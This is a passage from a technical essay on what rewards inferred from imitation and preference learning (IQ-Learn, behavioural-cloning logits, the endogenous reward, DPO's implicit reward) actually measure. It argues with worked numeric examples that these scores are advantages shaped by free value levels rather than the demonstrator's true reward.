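The one-to-one match between Q-functions and rewards can obscure this problem. *DO-IQS* (2025), which adapts IQ-Learn to decisions about when to stop a process, describes IQ-Learn as recovering the Q-function behind the expert's behavior, and from it the reward. The second step is right because each Q-function has only one reward, but the expert's behavior doesn't determine the Q-function.

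In the extreme case, the Q-function is log π, the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities. Its soft value is zero in every state, so the operator subtracts nothing and returns log π, which is the soft advantage. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) call this the trivial estimator of the reward. It fits the observed behavior perfectly but isn't the true reward. Someone could therefore clone a policy, apply the operator correctly and still mistake an advantage for a reward.

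### What the penalty selects

Only the penalty ψ distinguishes among these candidates. Kang describes the selected reward as the one the penalty favors, not as the true reward identified from the data. The usual penalty is the mean square of the derived reward over the demonstrator's visits, so it favors rewards close to zero. Garg and colleagues note that their offline objective, which uses only recorded data, is the same as that of conservative Q-learning when every reward is zero.

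The woman with the key shows what this preference can do. Suppose that her choice probabilities are known exactly, the end state has a value of zero, and the penalty is so weak that it only decides among Q-functions that fit her choices equally well. As before, there is no discounting. Minimizing the mean square then gives a value of 0.399 at the start and 0.221 with the key in hand, where the true values are 3.066 and 4.018. The operator turns the corresponding Q-values into these rewards:

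| State and action | True reward | Soft advantage | Reward derived by IQ-Learn's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: take the key | −1 | −0.048 | 0.130 |
| Start: leave | 0 | −3.066 | −2.667 |
| Key held: open the chest | 4 | −0.018 | 0.202 |
| Key held: leave | 0 | −4.018 | −3.798 |

The derived reward for fetching the key is positive and almost as large as the reward for opening the chest, although fetching the key is the one thing she dislikes. If the chest disappears and taking the key ends the episode, a softmax agent with these rewards still takes the key 94% of the time, compared with 27% for an agent with her true reward. The agent values the key for its own sake, even though the operator has been applied correctly.

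The penalty produces this result because the woman is predictable. She nearly always takes the key and opens the chest, so a reward can fit her behavior with little penalty if it is near zero for those actions and very negative only for the rare alternatives. The squared rewards in an average episode add up to 15.9 for her true reward, 0.72 for the advantages and 0.63 for the derived reward. In general, if a demonstrator is almost certain to take one action in each state, the log-probabilities of nearly all her actions are close to zero, so her advantages incur almost no penalty.

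A different penalty selects a different reward. Garg and colleagues show that, at the solution, the reward for an action depends on the ratio of the learner's visits to the demonstrator's. With one version of the squared penalty, it is

r(s,a) = 2(1 − learner's visits / demonstrator's visits)

A positive reward therefore marks something the learner still does too rarely. Another penalty replaces this formula with a logarithm of the ratio, and another leaves only its sign. If the learner matched the demonstrator exactly, the squared penalty would give a reward of zero everywhere. In practice the entropy bonus keeps the learner a little more random than the demonstrator, and the reward reflects the remaining mismatch. (With a weaker penalty, a larger number replaces the 2 and the mismatch shrinks.)

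### How closely the derived rewards match the true ones

Garg and colleagues did find that the rewards from IQ-Learn correlated with the true rewards in standard test environments:

| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 0.99 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 0.99 |
| LunarLander | 0.92 |
| Half-Cheetah (a running robot) | 0.86 |
| Pong | 0.67 |

On Hopper, with ten demonstrations, the corresponding figures were 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, a simpler imitation method. In a small grid world, IQ-Learn also produced rewards very similar to those of classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and did so more than three times as fast. This agreement is weaker evidence because the classical method also has to choose among equivalent rewards.

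The Hopper figure compares totals for whole episodes. The Cartpole figure must also concern totals, because every step there earns the same reward until the pole falls, and correlation with a constant is undefined. Totals are the part of the reward that demonstrations can determine. In the example with the key, the three courses of action have true returns of 3, 0 and −1 and derived returns of 0.333, −2.667 and −3.667. Each derived return is 2.667 below the true one, so the totals correlate perfectly. The correlation for individual actions, weighted by how often the woman takes each, is only 0.17. A high correlation between totals is therefore good evidence that a score can rank episodes in the original environment, but not that it assigns the reward to the right steps.

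Even a high correlation for individual steps would not show that the recovered rewards are accurate elsewhere if those steps came from states the demonstrator visited. Rawat and Rust point out that IQ-Learn's objective constrains the Q-values only for what the expert does, and a new agent may behave differently. Correlation is also unaffected by adding a constant to every step's reward, though such a constant can make an agent prolong an episode or end it early.

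*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) gives IQ-Learn a harsher test, using a simulated bus company manager who decides in each period whether to maintain an engine or replace it. Maintenance costs more as the mileage rises from 1 to 20 units, while replacement always costs 5 and resets the mileage. IQ-Learn's derived rewards were off by an average of 114% with records of 50 buses over 100 periods, and by 119% with 5,000 buses. Guessing zero for every reward would have given an error of 100%.

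GLADIUS, the paper's own method, had an error of 3.4% with 50 buses and 0.12% with 5,000. The comparison is uneven because GLADIUS starts with the true reward of one action in every state (the anchor action) and IQ-Learn does not. A percentage error also counts shifts in the reward that don't affect behavior in the same environment. The test does show that more data of the same kind cannot replace the missing information.

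In separate experiments, Kang and colleagues found that IQ-Learn still imitated well. With seven demonstrations, it scored 105% of the expert's average on LunarLander and 100% on Cartpole. Good imitation and highly correlated totals can occur alongside large errors in the reward. In the example with the key, the policy and the ranking of episodes are perfect, but the derived rewards are off by 113% for taking the key and 95% for opening the chest.

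### What happened in changed environments

Garg and colleagues also tested IQ-Learn when the starting position or the goal differed from those in the demonstrations. In LunarLander, the demonstrations began at the top center of the screen, but the learner began near the top left. A learner trained only on the recorded data tended to fly out of the frame. One that could also practice in the altered environment learned to move to the center and then land as the expert did. It achieved an average return of 250 with ten demonstrations.

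In the other test, a simulated arm had to reach a target whose position changed in every episode. The expert's average return was about 990.

| Demonstrations | IQ-Learn, recorded data only | IQ-Learn with practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 271 |
| 5 | 120 | 485 |
| 10 | 211 | 545 |
| 20 | 325 | 735 |
| 50 | not reported | 926 |

With 50 demonstrations, behavioral cloning reached 325 and GAIL 440. IQ-Learn can evidently learn behavior that transfers to new targets. However, these tests measured how well the learner itself adapted, often with further training. None of them used a reward learned in one environment to train a new agent under different dynamics.

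Q-values can help an imitator recover from mistakes. Garg and colleagues tested this on a small task where a good action sometimes leads to a state that the expert never visited in the demonstration. Behavioral cloning had no data on what to do there and scored about 54 out of 100, while IQ-Learn scored 100. When the penalty also covers states that the learner visits, it keeps the derived rewards small in unfamiliar states. The Q-values there then mostly reflect where each action leads, so actions that return to the expert's path have high Q-values. That doesn't mean the expert valued those actions for their own sake.

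Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they cannot simply be reused in another environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes transfer when the dynamics, the discount and the entropy bonus may all change. When the reward is estimated first and then used for planning, part of the error from the first stage passes directly into the second. Carrying out both stages together removes that part, although other errors from the original environment remain. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) build on the finding that transfer is possible with demonstrations from sufficiently different dynamics. They choose which dynamics to observe so that fewer demonstrations are needed.

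### Related methods

SQIL (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2020) runs soft Q-learning with a reward of 1 for every demonstrated step and 0 for every step the learner takes, without trying to infer the demonstrator's reward. A high Q-value means that an action leads to a lot of behavior like the demonstrator's. If the training data contain equal numbers of demonstrator and learner steps and the learner imitates perfectly, every action has an average reward of one half, whatever the demonstrator wanted. Garg and colleagues object that the same step can receive either reward, which may make training unstable near the end.

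ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson published in 2020, also learns a function like a Q-function while trying to match the demonstrator's visits. Its implied reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's visits to the learner's, so it too becomes uninformative when the two match. ValueDICE may improve imitation less than it first seemed to. Kang cites 2022 work by Li and colleagues that attributes its gains over a strong version of behavioral cloning entirely to differences in network architecture and regularization.

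Later work on IQ-Learn has mostly changed the penalty. *LS-IQ* (2023) applies a squared penalty to a mixture of the expert's and the learner's steps, and finds a close connection to SQIL. It also finds that the sign of IQ-Learn's rewards can encourage an agent to lengthen or shorten episodes regardless of the task, and modifies the inverse Bellman operator to correct this reward bias. *RIZE* (2025) makes the regularization adaptive. These changes can improve imitation, but a new penalty alone gives no new evidence about which of the equivalent rewards the demonstrator has.

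Inverse Preference Learning (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) applies the operator to preference pairs. It fits a Q-function so that the derived rewards, summed over each segment, predict which segment a judge prefers, without a separate reward network. Adding c(s) to the Q-values usually changes the comparison between two segments that start or end in different states, so preferences can rule out some rewards that demonstrations leave open. This only helps if the judge compares the summed rewards inside the segments.

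## What do the logits of a policy trained by imitation measure?

Behavioral cloning makes no attempt to infer a reward. It trains a network to predict the demonstrator's next action. The network gives each action a raw score f(s,a), called a logit, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(f(s,a)) / Σ exp(f(s,b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in s. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If the woman with the key takes it on 953 of 1,000 visits to the drawer, the best-fitting probability is 95.3%. Kang shows that the average training loss has two parts. One is the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, which the network cannot affect. The other measures how far the network's probabilities diverge from hers and is zero only when they match.

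An agent with soft Q-values chooses actions by the same formula, with Q(s,a)/β in place of f(s,a). Several recent papers therefore call the logits of a cloned policy soft Q-values, and some derive a reward from a language model's logits. The name is defensible, but it implies much less about what the demonstrator wants than it seems to.

### Every softmax policy is optimal for some reward

Any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for the reward β log π(a|s), so there is always some reward for which its logits are soft Q-values, whatever process produced the data. This is true even of a program that predicts tomorrow's weather from today's, although the weather has no preference between rain and sunshine. Calling logits soft Q-values is therefore informative only when it refers to a particular reward, such as the one a demonstrator was actually pursuing.

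Even when the demonstrator does choose by softmax from her own Q-values, cloning does not recover them, because the likelihood depends only on the differences between the logits in each state. A network whose logits at the drawer equal the woman's Q-values, 3.018 and 0, matches her choice probabilities exactly, but so does one with logits of 0 and −3.018, or 103.018 and 100. Subtracting log Σ exp f(s,b) from each logit gives her soft advantages in all three cases, so the data do determine those.

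The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the network's probability for that action minus the action's frequency in the data. These differences sum to zero over the actions in a state, so the loss never directly pushes all the logits up or down together. Their average can still drift during training, because the same weights produce the logits for many states. Its final value depends on the initial weights, the architecture and the optimizer, none of which reflects what the demonstrator wants.

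### Text as a decision process

For a language model, the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The dynamics append the token to the text. The response ends when the model chooses an end marker or reaches a maximum length, and the end state has a value of zero. Researchers usually set γ = 1.

These dynamics are deterministic, so applying the inverse soft Bellman operator requires no averaging over next states. Text only grows, so it never returns to an earlier state. But every prefix is a separate state with its own free level.

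*Beyond Imitation* proves that supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioral cloning on example responses, is a special case of IQ-Learn in this setting. As in Kang's derivation, the values telescope along each response and leave only the log-likelihood of its tokens.

The proof requires what the paper calls a linear conjugate, which amounts to leaving out the penalty on rewards. Many rewards fit the same behavior, and IQ-Learn can select among them only through that penalty. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore equivalent to the one version of IQ-Learn that does not select among them.

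*Beyond Imitation* also proves that the error in the estimated reward is at most a constant times the error in matching the demonstrator's visits. This guarantee doesn't cover the reward behind a fine-tuned model, because it requires a strongly convex penalty, such as a squared one, and the equivalence with fine-tuning holds when there is no penalty. The guarantee also measures error relative to the reward at which the learner matches the demonstrator exactly. The proof shows that this reward minimizes the penalty, so with a squared penalty it is zero everywhere, regardless of what the demonstrator wanted.

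For the token-level reward, the paper relies on the identity

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

and concludes that the log-probability is a shaped version of the task's reward. If r is the reward derived from the network's own logits, the identity holds for any network, because V(s') and V(s) are the same quantities that went into computing r. If r is the reward that the writers of the demonstrations were pursuing, the identity holds only if they were soft-optimal for it and the network has learned their probabilities. The conclusion about shaping then follows, but the V terms must come from the writers' true values and not from the network's logits. In practice the researchers dropped the V terms from their reward, and when they kept the network's own values, training gave worse results on all four models they tested.

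They then subtracted the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning, because log-probabilities alone favor short responses. The resulting score measures how much the second half of training changed each token's log-probability. If the model had already matched the demonstrations by the halfway point, every token would score zero.

In an example from the paper, a worked answer computes pay for five hours of overtime at 1.2 times a rate of $10. When the researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2, the 2 before the decimal point received a low score, while the scores of most other tokens barely moved. An advantage should behave this way, since 2 is a much worse choice than 1 at that point. The low score helps locate the mistake, but it is not evidence that anyone values the digit 1 for its own sake.

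### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go one step further and apply the inverse soft Bellman operator to the logits themselves. They call the result the *endogenous reward*, because it comes from inside a language model and requires no preference data or further training. With β = 1, it is

r(s,a) = f(s,a) − V(s'), where V(s) = log Σ exp f(s,b)

Since f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), the reward of a token is its log-probability plus V(s) − V(s'). Over a whole response y to a prompt x, the values between the beginning and the end cancel:

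r(y) = log π(y|x) + V(x)

The total is the log-likelihood of the response plus a number that depends only on the prompt, so it ranks responses to the same prompt exactly as the model's probabilities do. Totals for different prompts are not comparable, because V(x) depends on the free level.

How the total is split among the tokens also depends on the free levels. Suppose a model starts its answer to a prompt with "Thank" half the time, and follows "Thank" with "you" 90% of the time. The three networks below all have these probabilities and V(x) = 0, and differ only in the level of the logits after "Thank".

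| Token | Log-probability | Reward if V after "Thank" is 0 | Reward if it is 3 | Reward if it is −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank" | −0.69 | −0.69 | −3.69 | 2.31 |
| "you" | −0.11 | −0.11 | 2.89 | −3.11 |
| Total | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

Someone who read these rewards literally would conclude from the network with V = 3 that the writer dislikes saying "Thank" and does so only to say "you", and would conclude the opposite from the network with V = −3. Yet both networks produce the same text with the same probabilities. For any single response, suitable values of V can split the total reward among the tokens in any way, so the endogenous reward can't be used to tell which tokens the writer wanted for their own sake and which were only a means to later ones. If a developer added a penalty during training that pulled every V to zero, the token rewards would be plain log-probabilities,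 which are soft advantages.

Li and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that nobody can approximate the true reward even with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, so they make no claim about the error in the reward itself. Their theorem compares two responses to the same prompt. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the responses' difference in true total reward equals their difference in log-likelihood under her policy. A model that approximates her policy will then predict nearly the same preferences as her true reward.

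The guarantee weakens as responses get longer. With β = 1, the theorem limits the error in a predicted preference to half the number of tokens times the largest error in any log-probability. For a response of 400 tokens and a largest error of only 0.01, the limit is 2. The error in the preference is a total variation distance, which never exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case, though the actual error may be small.

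A response's likelihood also depends on how many ways there are to say the same thing. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. It answers Canberra 60% of the time, split equally among six phrasings, and Sydney 40% of the time, split equally between two. Each correct response then has a probability of 10% and each wrong one 20%, so the endogenous reward is higher for a wrong response than for a correct one by log 2, or 0.69.

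Developers can avoid this problem by showing a model a question and an answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and using the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Li and colleagues present this as a special case of their formula, with "Yes" as a one-token response. But the prompt now includes the answer, so V(x) differs between answers and no longer cancels in comparisons between them. The two methods agree only if every V(x) is zero. They also measure different things, namely how likely the model is to write the answer and how likely it is to judge the answer correct.

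The endogenous reward adds no information about preferences between responses to what the model's probabilities already contained. As with any soft advantage, an agent with the matching entropy bonus would copy the original model, and one without the bonus would always give the most likely response to each prompt. Li and colleagues note that repeating the procedure on the new policy gains nothing, because that policy is already optimal for the reward. Any benefit from the first round must come from changing how the model uses what it has learned, for example by making it concentrate on its more likely responses.

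### Do logits encode a reward for logic?

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the logits as "the optimal Q-function" for a particular inverse reinforcement learning objective. "An optimal Q-function" would be more accurate, because every set of logits that gives the same probabilities maximizes that objective.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim, in *LC-ERD*, that logits are inherently soft Q-functions and that a language model implicitly learns a reward that captures the logical consistency of its training data. The first part of their proof correctly shows that next-token prediction and the unpenalized inverse problem have the same set of solutions, but that set contains a different reward for every choice of levels.

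The softmax doesn't remove this ambiguity, although Chen and colleagues argue that it does. They say that a model must normalize its probabilities over a finite vocabulary at every step, and that this anchors the potential and makes the reward unique. But normalization constrains only the probabilities. Softmax turns logits of 3.018 and 0 into the same probabilities as 103.018 and 100, and all three "Thank" networks produce normalized probabilities. The logits do determine V(s), but different logits can fit the data equally well.

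They also call the recovered reward the smallest (minimum-norm) reward that fits the data, but next-token prediction has no term that keeps rewards small. IQ-Learn does have such a term, yet the small reward it selects is not necessarily the true one. In the example of the woman, that reward was positive for fetching the key.

Elsewhere in the same proof, Chen and colleagues treat the logit as approximately equal to the reward. That would be right if each token were a separate decision with no effect on later ones, because the Q-value would then equal the reward. But each token in a text changes what can follow, which is why the paper's own formula subtracts the value of the next state.

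These derivations don't involve logic and would work equally well for a model trained on valid proofs, horoscopes or random strings. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues call the derived reward "blind to structural logic" because it measures how likely a statement is, not whether it follows logically.

Their training method tries to correct this by adding a shaping term, whose potential is V(s) minus a weighted divergence D(s). The divergence measures how far the policy in training is from a consensus of sampled solutions. When they add the term, the V terms cancel, which leaves

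β log π_base(a|s) + λ[D(s) − γD(s')]

Here π_base is the original model and λ is the weight. Any information the levels of the logits might have held about Q-values is gone. The part in brackets is potential-based shaping, with −λD as the potential. If D stayed fixed and were zero at the end, the best policy would be the same as for the model's log-probabilities alone. In practice D changes as the policy learns, so the theorem doesn't establish what training will do.

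The method gets its information about correctness from a verifier. It samples 64 solutions to a problem, keeps those whose final answer the verifier accepts, and builds the consensus from them. A separate part of the training loss pulls the new model's logits toward that consensus. This may well improve reasoning, but the improvement would not show that the original logits encoded a reward for logic.

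The proof that this filtering gives an unbiased signal assumes that a solution passes the check exactly when its reasoning is valid. The assumption fails in one of the paper's own examples, where a sign error and a factoring error cancel and the solution reaches the right answer by invalid steps.

### Using an advantage on purpose

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* uses a similar score, the log-ratio of the cloned policy to a prior policy p, without presenting it as what the demonstrator ultimately wants. Under the method's assumptions, her full reward would be

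r(s,a) = β log[π(a|s)/p(a|s)] + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

The method keeps only the first term. The paper says that it does not seek the true reward and describes the log-ratio as a form of advantage. The score can depend on the demonstrator's environment because the aim is to improve an imitator in that same environment.

The score can guide an agent back when it strays from the demonstrations. Suppose a robot has four possible actions, the prior gives each of them 25%, and in some state the demonstrator takes one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. With β = 1, the usual action scores log(0.97/0.25) = 1.36 and each of the others scores −3.22. In a state the demonstrator never visited, the cloned policy should fall back on the prior, so every action scores zero. An agent that has strayed can then get positive scores only by returning to states the demonstrator visited and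 acting as the demonstrator did there.

This works only if the cloned policy falls back on the prior away from the data, and the researchers found that ordinary networks for continuous actions typically don't. Their policies tend to collapse to the limits of the action range there, which would give arbitrary actions high scores. The researchers therefore designed networks that do return to the prior. The same caution applies to logits in general, because Kang's result about the training loss covers only states that occur in the data. In other states, the likelihood doesn't constrain even the differences between logits, so the scores depend on how the network generalizes.

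The method also trains the new policy at a lower temperature than it used to compute the reward, because at the same temperature the new policy would only copy the cloned one.

### When the demonstrator is not soft-optimal

All four methods connect these scores to a demonstrator's true reward by assuming that she chooses by softmax from the soft Q-values of that reward. The network can fit her behavior perfectly even if she doesn't, so a good fit is no evidence for the assumption. If the assumption is false, the difference between two logits measures only the log odds that one token rather than the other comes next in texts that begin the same way.

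For text, the assumption fails most obviously because the training data come from many writers. Suppose half of them use British spelling, half use American, and nobody mixes the two. A model of the pooled data gives "colour" and "color" equal probability at first, but after "colour" it gives "centre" a much higher probability than "center". The derived reward describes a single writer who has no preference between the spellings and insists only on consistency, whereas every writer in the data preferred either British or American spelling.

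Writers also know things that the text so far does not reveal. Many biographies contain the words "She was born on", and each biographer continues with the right date. A model with no information about the woman can do no better than give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, or a log-probability of −5.9. Under the softmax model, this spread means that the writer was nearly indifferent between the dates, although each writer was certain. The economists' version of the model explains each choice by a private shock. That doesn't help, because the shocks in Kang's account are independent from one step to the next, but a biographer who mentions the birthday again will give the same date.

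Finally, if most texts on a subject contain the same myth, a model trained on them gives the myth a high likelihood and therefore a high endogenous reward. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own reward could amplify such errors and biases. They suggest combining this reward with occasional feedback from people or a system of rules.

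## What does the implicit reward of direct preference optimization measure?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for which one a judge preferred. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to such pairs and then trains the language model to get high scores from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model, because the trained language model and the model it started from together give every response a score. This score is the *implicit reward*:

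β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the trained model, and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The implicit reward is positive if training made the response more likely and negative if training made it less likely. It equals the judge's reward up to a constant for a complete response, and is an advantage for a single token.

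### The whole response as one action

Both approaches have the same aim. They look for the policy with the highest average reward, minus β times the average of log(π/π_ref). The second part is a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and it takes the place of the entropy bonus. The best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms gives

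r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

DPO also needs a model of the judge. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that she prefers one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the rewards are equal, she picks each one 50% of the time, and if they differ by 2, she picks the one with the higher reward 88% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so Z(x) cancels. DPO can therefore adjust π directly until the differences in implicit reward fit the labels as well as possible.

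In this derivation the response is a single action, and the episode ends after it. There is no future value, so the Q-value equals the reward. The term β log Z(x) is V(x), the value of the prompt, which makes the implicit reward an advantage, r(x,y) − V(x). But V(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so a difference between two implicit rewards is a difference between two rewards. Nobody who reads the score this way mistakes a means for an end. (The judge may like a response for what she can do with it afterward, but that lies outside the decision process.)

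The constant does matter when comparing responses to different prompts. If every response to some prompt is worth 2, there is no reason for training to change the model there, and every response has an implicit reward of 0. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues therefore treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The constant cancels only when training compares pairs of responses to the same prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that a method trained on ratings of single responses has to learn V(x) explicitly.

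### The same model, token by token

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived DPO a second time with single tokens as the actions, using the same undiscounted decision process for text as before. The reward of a response is now the sum of its tokens' rewards. With the penalty applied at every token, the best policy satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

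β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

The paper includes β log π_ref in the Q-value so that the trained model's logits can serve as the Q-function. This changes neither V nor the last line.

The last line gives the implicit reward of one token, and it is an advantage. Over a complete response, the values between the first and the last cancel as usual:

Σ β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Σ r(s,a) − V(x)

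V(x) then cancels in the comparison of two responses because both start from the same prompt. There is no value term at the end of either response because both run to the end state. If one stopped earlier, the comparison would also include the value of whatever could still follow.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so both derivations lead to the same training loss, procedure and trained model. But only the second explains what the individual token scores are.

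### A two-token example

An invented example shows the difference. Every answer has two tokens, first A or B and then C or D. The reference policy gives each option a probability of 1/2 at both steps, and β = 1. The judge assigns a reward of 2 to the answer "A C" and 0 to the other three.

Each whole answer has a reference probability of 25%, and V(start) = ln((e² + 3)/4) = 0.954. The trained model writes "A C" 71% of the time and each of the others just under 10%. The implicit reward for the whole answer is about 1.05 for "A C" and −0.95 for each of the others. The difference is 2, which matches the difference in true reward.

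The token scores require the values after the first token:

V(after A) = ln(½e² + ½e⁰) = 1.434

V(after B) = ln(½e⁰ + ½e⁰) = 0

| Token | Judge's reward | Implicit reward | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.434 − 0.954 = 0.479 | 81% |
| B | 0 | 0 − 0.954 = −0.954 | 19% |
| C after A | 2 | 2 − 1.434 = 0.566 | 88% |
| D after A | 0 | 0 − 1.434 = −1.434 | 12% |
| C or D after B | 0 | 0 | 50% each |

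The scores for A and C sum to 2 − 0.954, the implicit reward of the whole answer. The judge gives no reward for A, but A's score is 46% of this total because A makes C possible. D after A has the lowest score in the table, even though the judge rewards "A D" no less than "B C", because by writing D the model gives up a reward it could still have earned.

If a length limit cut every answer to one token, the judge would have no preference between A and B. The old implicit rewards would still be 1.434 higher for A, and a model trained on them with the same penalty would write A 81% of the time.

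The split between A and C also depends on the reference policy. Suppose the judge's reward stays the same but the reference policy has a different habit after A:

| Reference probability of C after A | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of C | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.030 | 1.938 | 2% |
| 50% | 0.479 | 0.566 | 46% |
| 99% | 0.565 | 0.009 | 98% |

If the reference policy almost always writes C after A, A gets nearly all the credit because choosing it practically determines the outcome. If the policy almost never writes C after A, the credit goes to C. The judge's preference is the same in every row, so the token scores show where the reference policy was likely to miss the reward, not which token the judge cared about.

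### What it means to represent any dense reward

A *dense* reward can score every token, not only the finished response. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any dense reward up to potential-based shaping. This means that for each dense reward, some policy has an implicit reward with the same optimal policy and the same predicted preferences between complete responses. They conclude that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any token-level reward, as long as the compared responses share a prompt and run to the end.

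They also prove that the one-to-one match between rewards and Q-functions, on which IQ-Learn relies, holds for text when rewards aren't discounted. The proof works backward from the end of the text and requires that the process can never return to an earlier state, so it doesn't apply to decision processes in general. They do extend it to image generators that remove noise in a fixed number of steps.

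These results are correct, but many rewards are equivalent in this sense. Since every prefix of a text can have its own potential, two token-level rewards are equivalent whenever they give the same totals to all complete responses. A second judge might like A for its own sake, with a reward of 2, and dislike D after A, with a reward of −2. Her totals for the four answers are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the same as the first judge's. Both judges would label any pair of complete answers with the same probabilities, so DPO would train the same model for both, however many pairs were collected. Token A would score 0.479 in each case, although only the second judge likes A for its own sake.

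Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues write that DPO always fits the optimal advantage for some reward, and that the training data determine how close this is to the advantage for the true reward. Some later papers read more into the token scores. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, write out the identity with both value terms, drop those terms because they cancel over a response, and call the remaining log-ratio a reward function that marks each token's contribution. That description is accurate if "contribution" means how much the token changed the expected total reward, but not if it means how much the judge valued the token. Their method uses the scores to select the most extreme 30% of tokens for training, which doesn't require the scores to measure how much the judge valued each token.

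Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, solve a separate optimization problem at each position, as if no token affected later ones. Their formula includes the value of the current text but omits the value of the text after the next token is added. In the two-token example, it would give A a reward 1.434 higher than B's, although both rewards are actually zero. They acknowledge that, because of shaping, the token scores are not uniquely determined, and they adopt the log-ratio as a reproducible convention. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes the same score as the local deviation of the trained policy from the reference policy. That description is true of any two models, regardless of what the judge wanted or how well training went.

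*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) correctly identifies the log-ratio as the optimal advantage, but then multiplies it by a quality score that GPT-4 gave to the surrounding sentence. The values along a response still cancel if the weight on each token depends only on the text before it. A score for a finished sentence also depends on the token itself and the ones after it, so the cancellation is no longer guaranteed. The method may still train better models, and it did slightly better than ordinary DPO in the paper's tests, but its token scores can no longer be interpreted simply as advantages.

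### Evidence from summaries of Reddit posts

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for the predicted token scores in Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model that they trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 and was then offered $38,000. The researchers introduced two errors into a correct summary, raising the offer to $250,000 and turning the entry-level job into a management position. The implicit rewards of the erroneous tokens stood out, while those of the other tokens stayed about the same. The paper gives two similar examples, one with an invented "busted knee" and one with an "iPhone" that doesn't belong in the summary.

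The training data had labels for whole summaries, so the example shows that such labels can produce scores that locate an error. An advantage should behave this way, as with the altered overtime rate in *Beyond Imitation*. Writing "250" lowers the value of the text. The next tokens are compared with this lower value, so their scores don't count the mistake again.

But the example can't show whether the scores are advantages or rewards, since a wrong salary would score low under either reading. The two readings would give different scores to a token that is harmless in itself but makes a later error likely. For example, a summary might open with a true clause after which the model usually invents something. The clause would have a reward of zero and a negative advantage. None of the three examples has this form. They also lack a control for surprise, such as a correct but unexpected number.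 The researchers call the evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies.

Later work suggests that the scores are often less precise. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares DPO with a modified version on a pair of responses. It finds that ordinary DPO doesn't give precise token-level preferences, while the modified version gives higher scores to the words that matter, such as "descending order".

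Zhao, Wang and Wu tracked token scores during DPO training. The tokens with the largest scores early in training overlapped by only 56% with those that had the largest scores late in training. Scores also fluctuated more at positions where the reference model's next-token prediction was more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.86. An earlier study found high scores on punctuation and line breaks, which Zhao, Wang and Wu attribute to an early stage of training. The judge's preferences don't change between checkpoints, so changes in the token ranking must partly reflect how far training has progressed. The scores exactly equal the advantages only when the policy is already optimal.

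### Search over likely responses

The identity also implies that searching for high reward is the same as searching for text that is likely under the trained model. Suppose a program looks for the next few tokens that maximize the sum of their rewards, their reference log-probabilities weighted by β, and the value of the text they lead to. Substituting the identity cancels the intermediate values and leaves β times the log-probability of those tokens under the trained model, plus a constant. The program therefore needs no separate value function.

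Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial responses at each step. GPT-4 compared the generated summaries of 256 held-out posts with the ones human judges had preferred. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer. The win rate of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning followed a similar pattern but peaked at two beams.

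In this use, it helps that the scores are advantages. In the two-token example, a search that kept only the partial answer with the highest reward so far would have to choose between A and B at random, whereas the implicit reward ranks A higher immediately.

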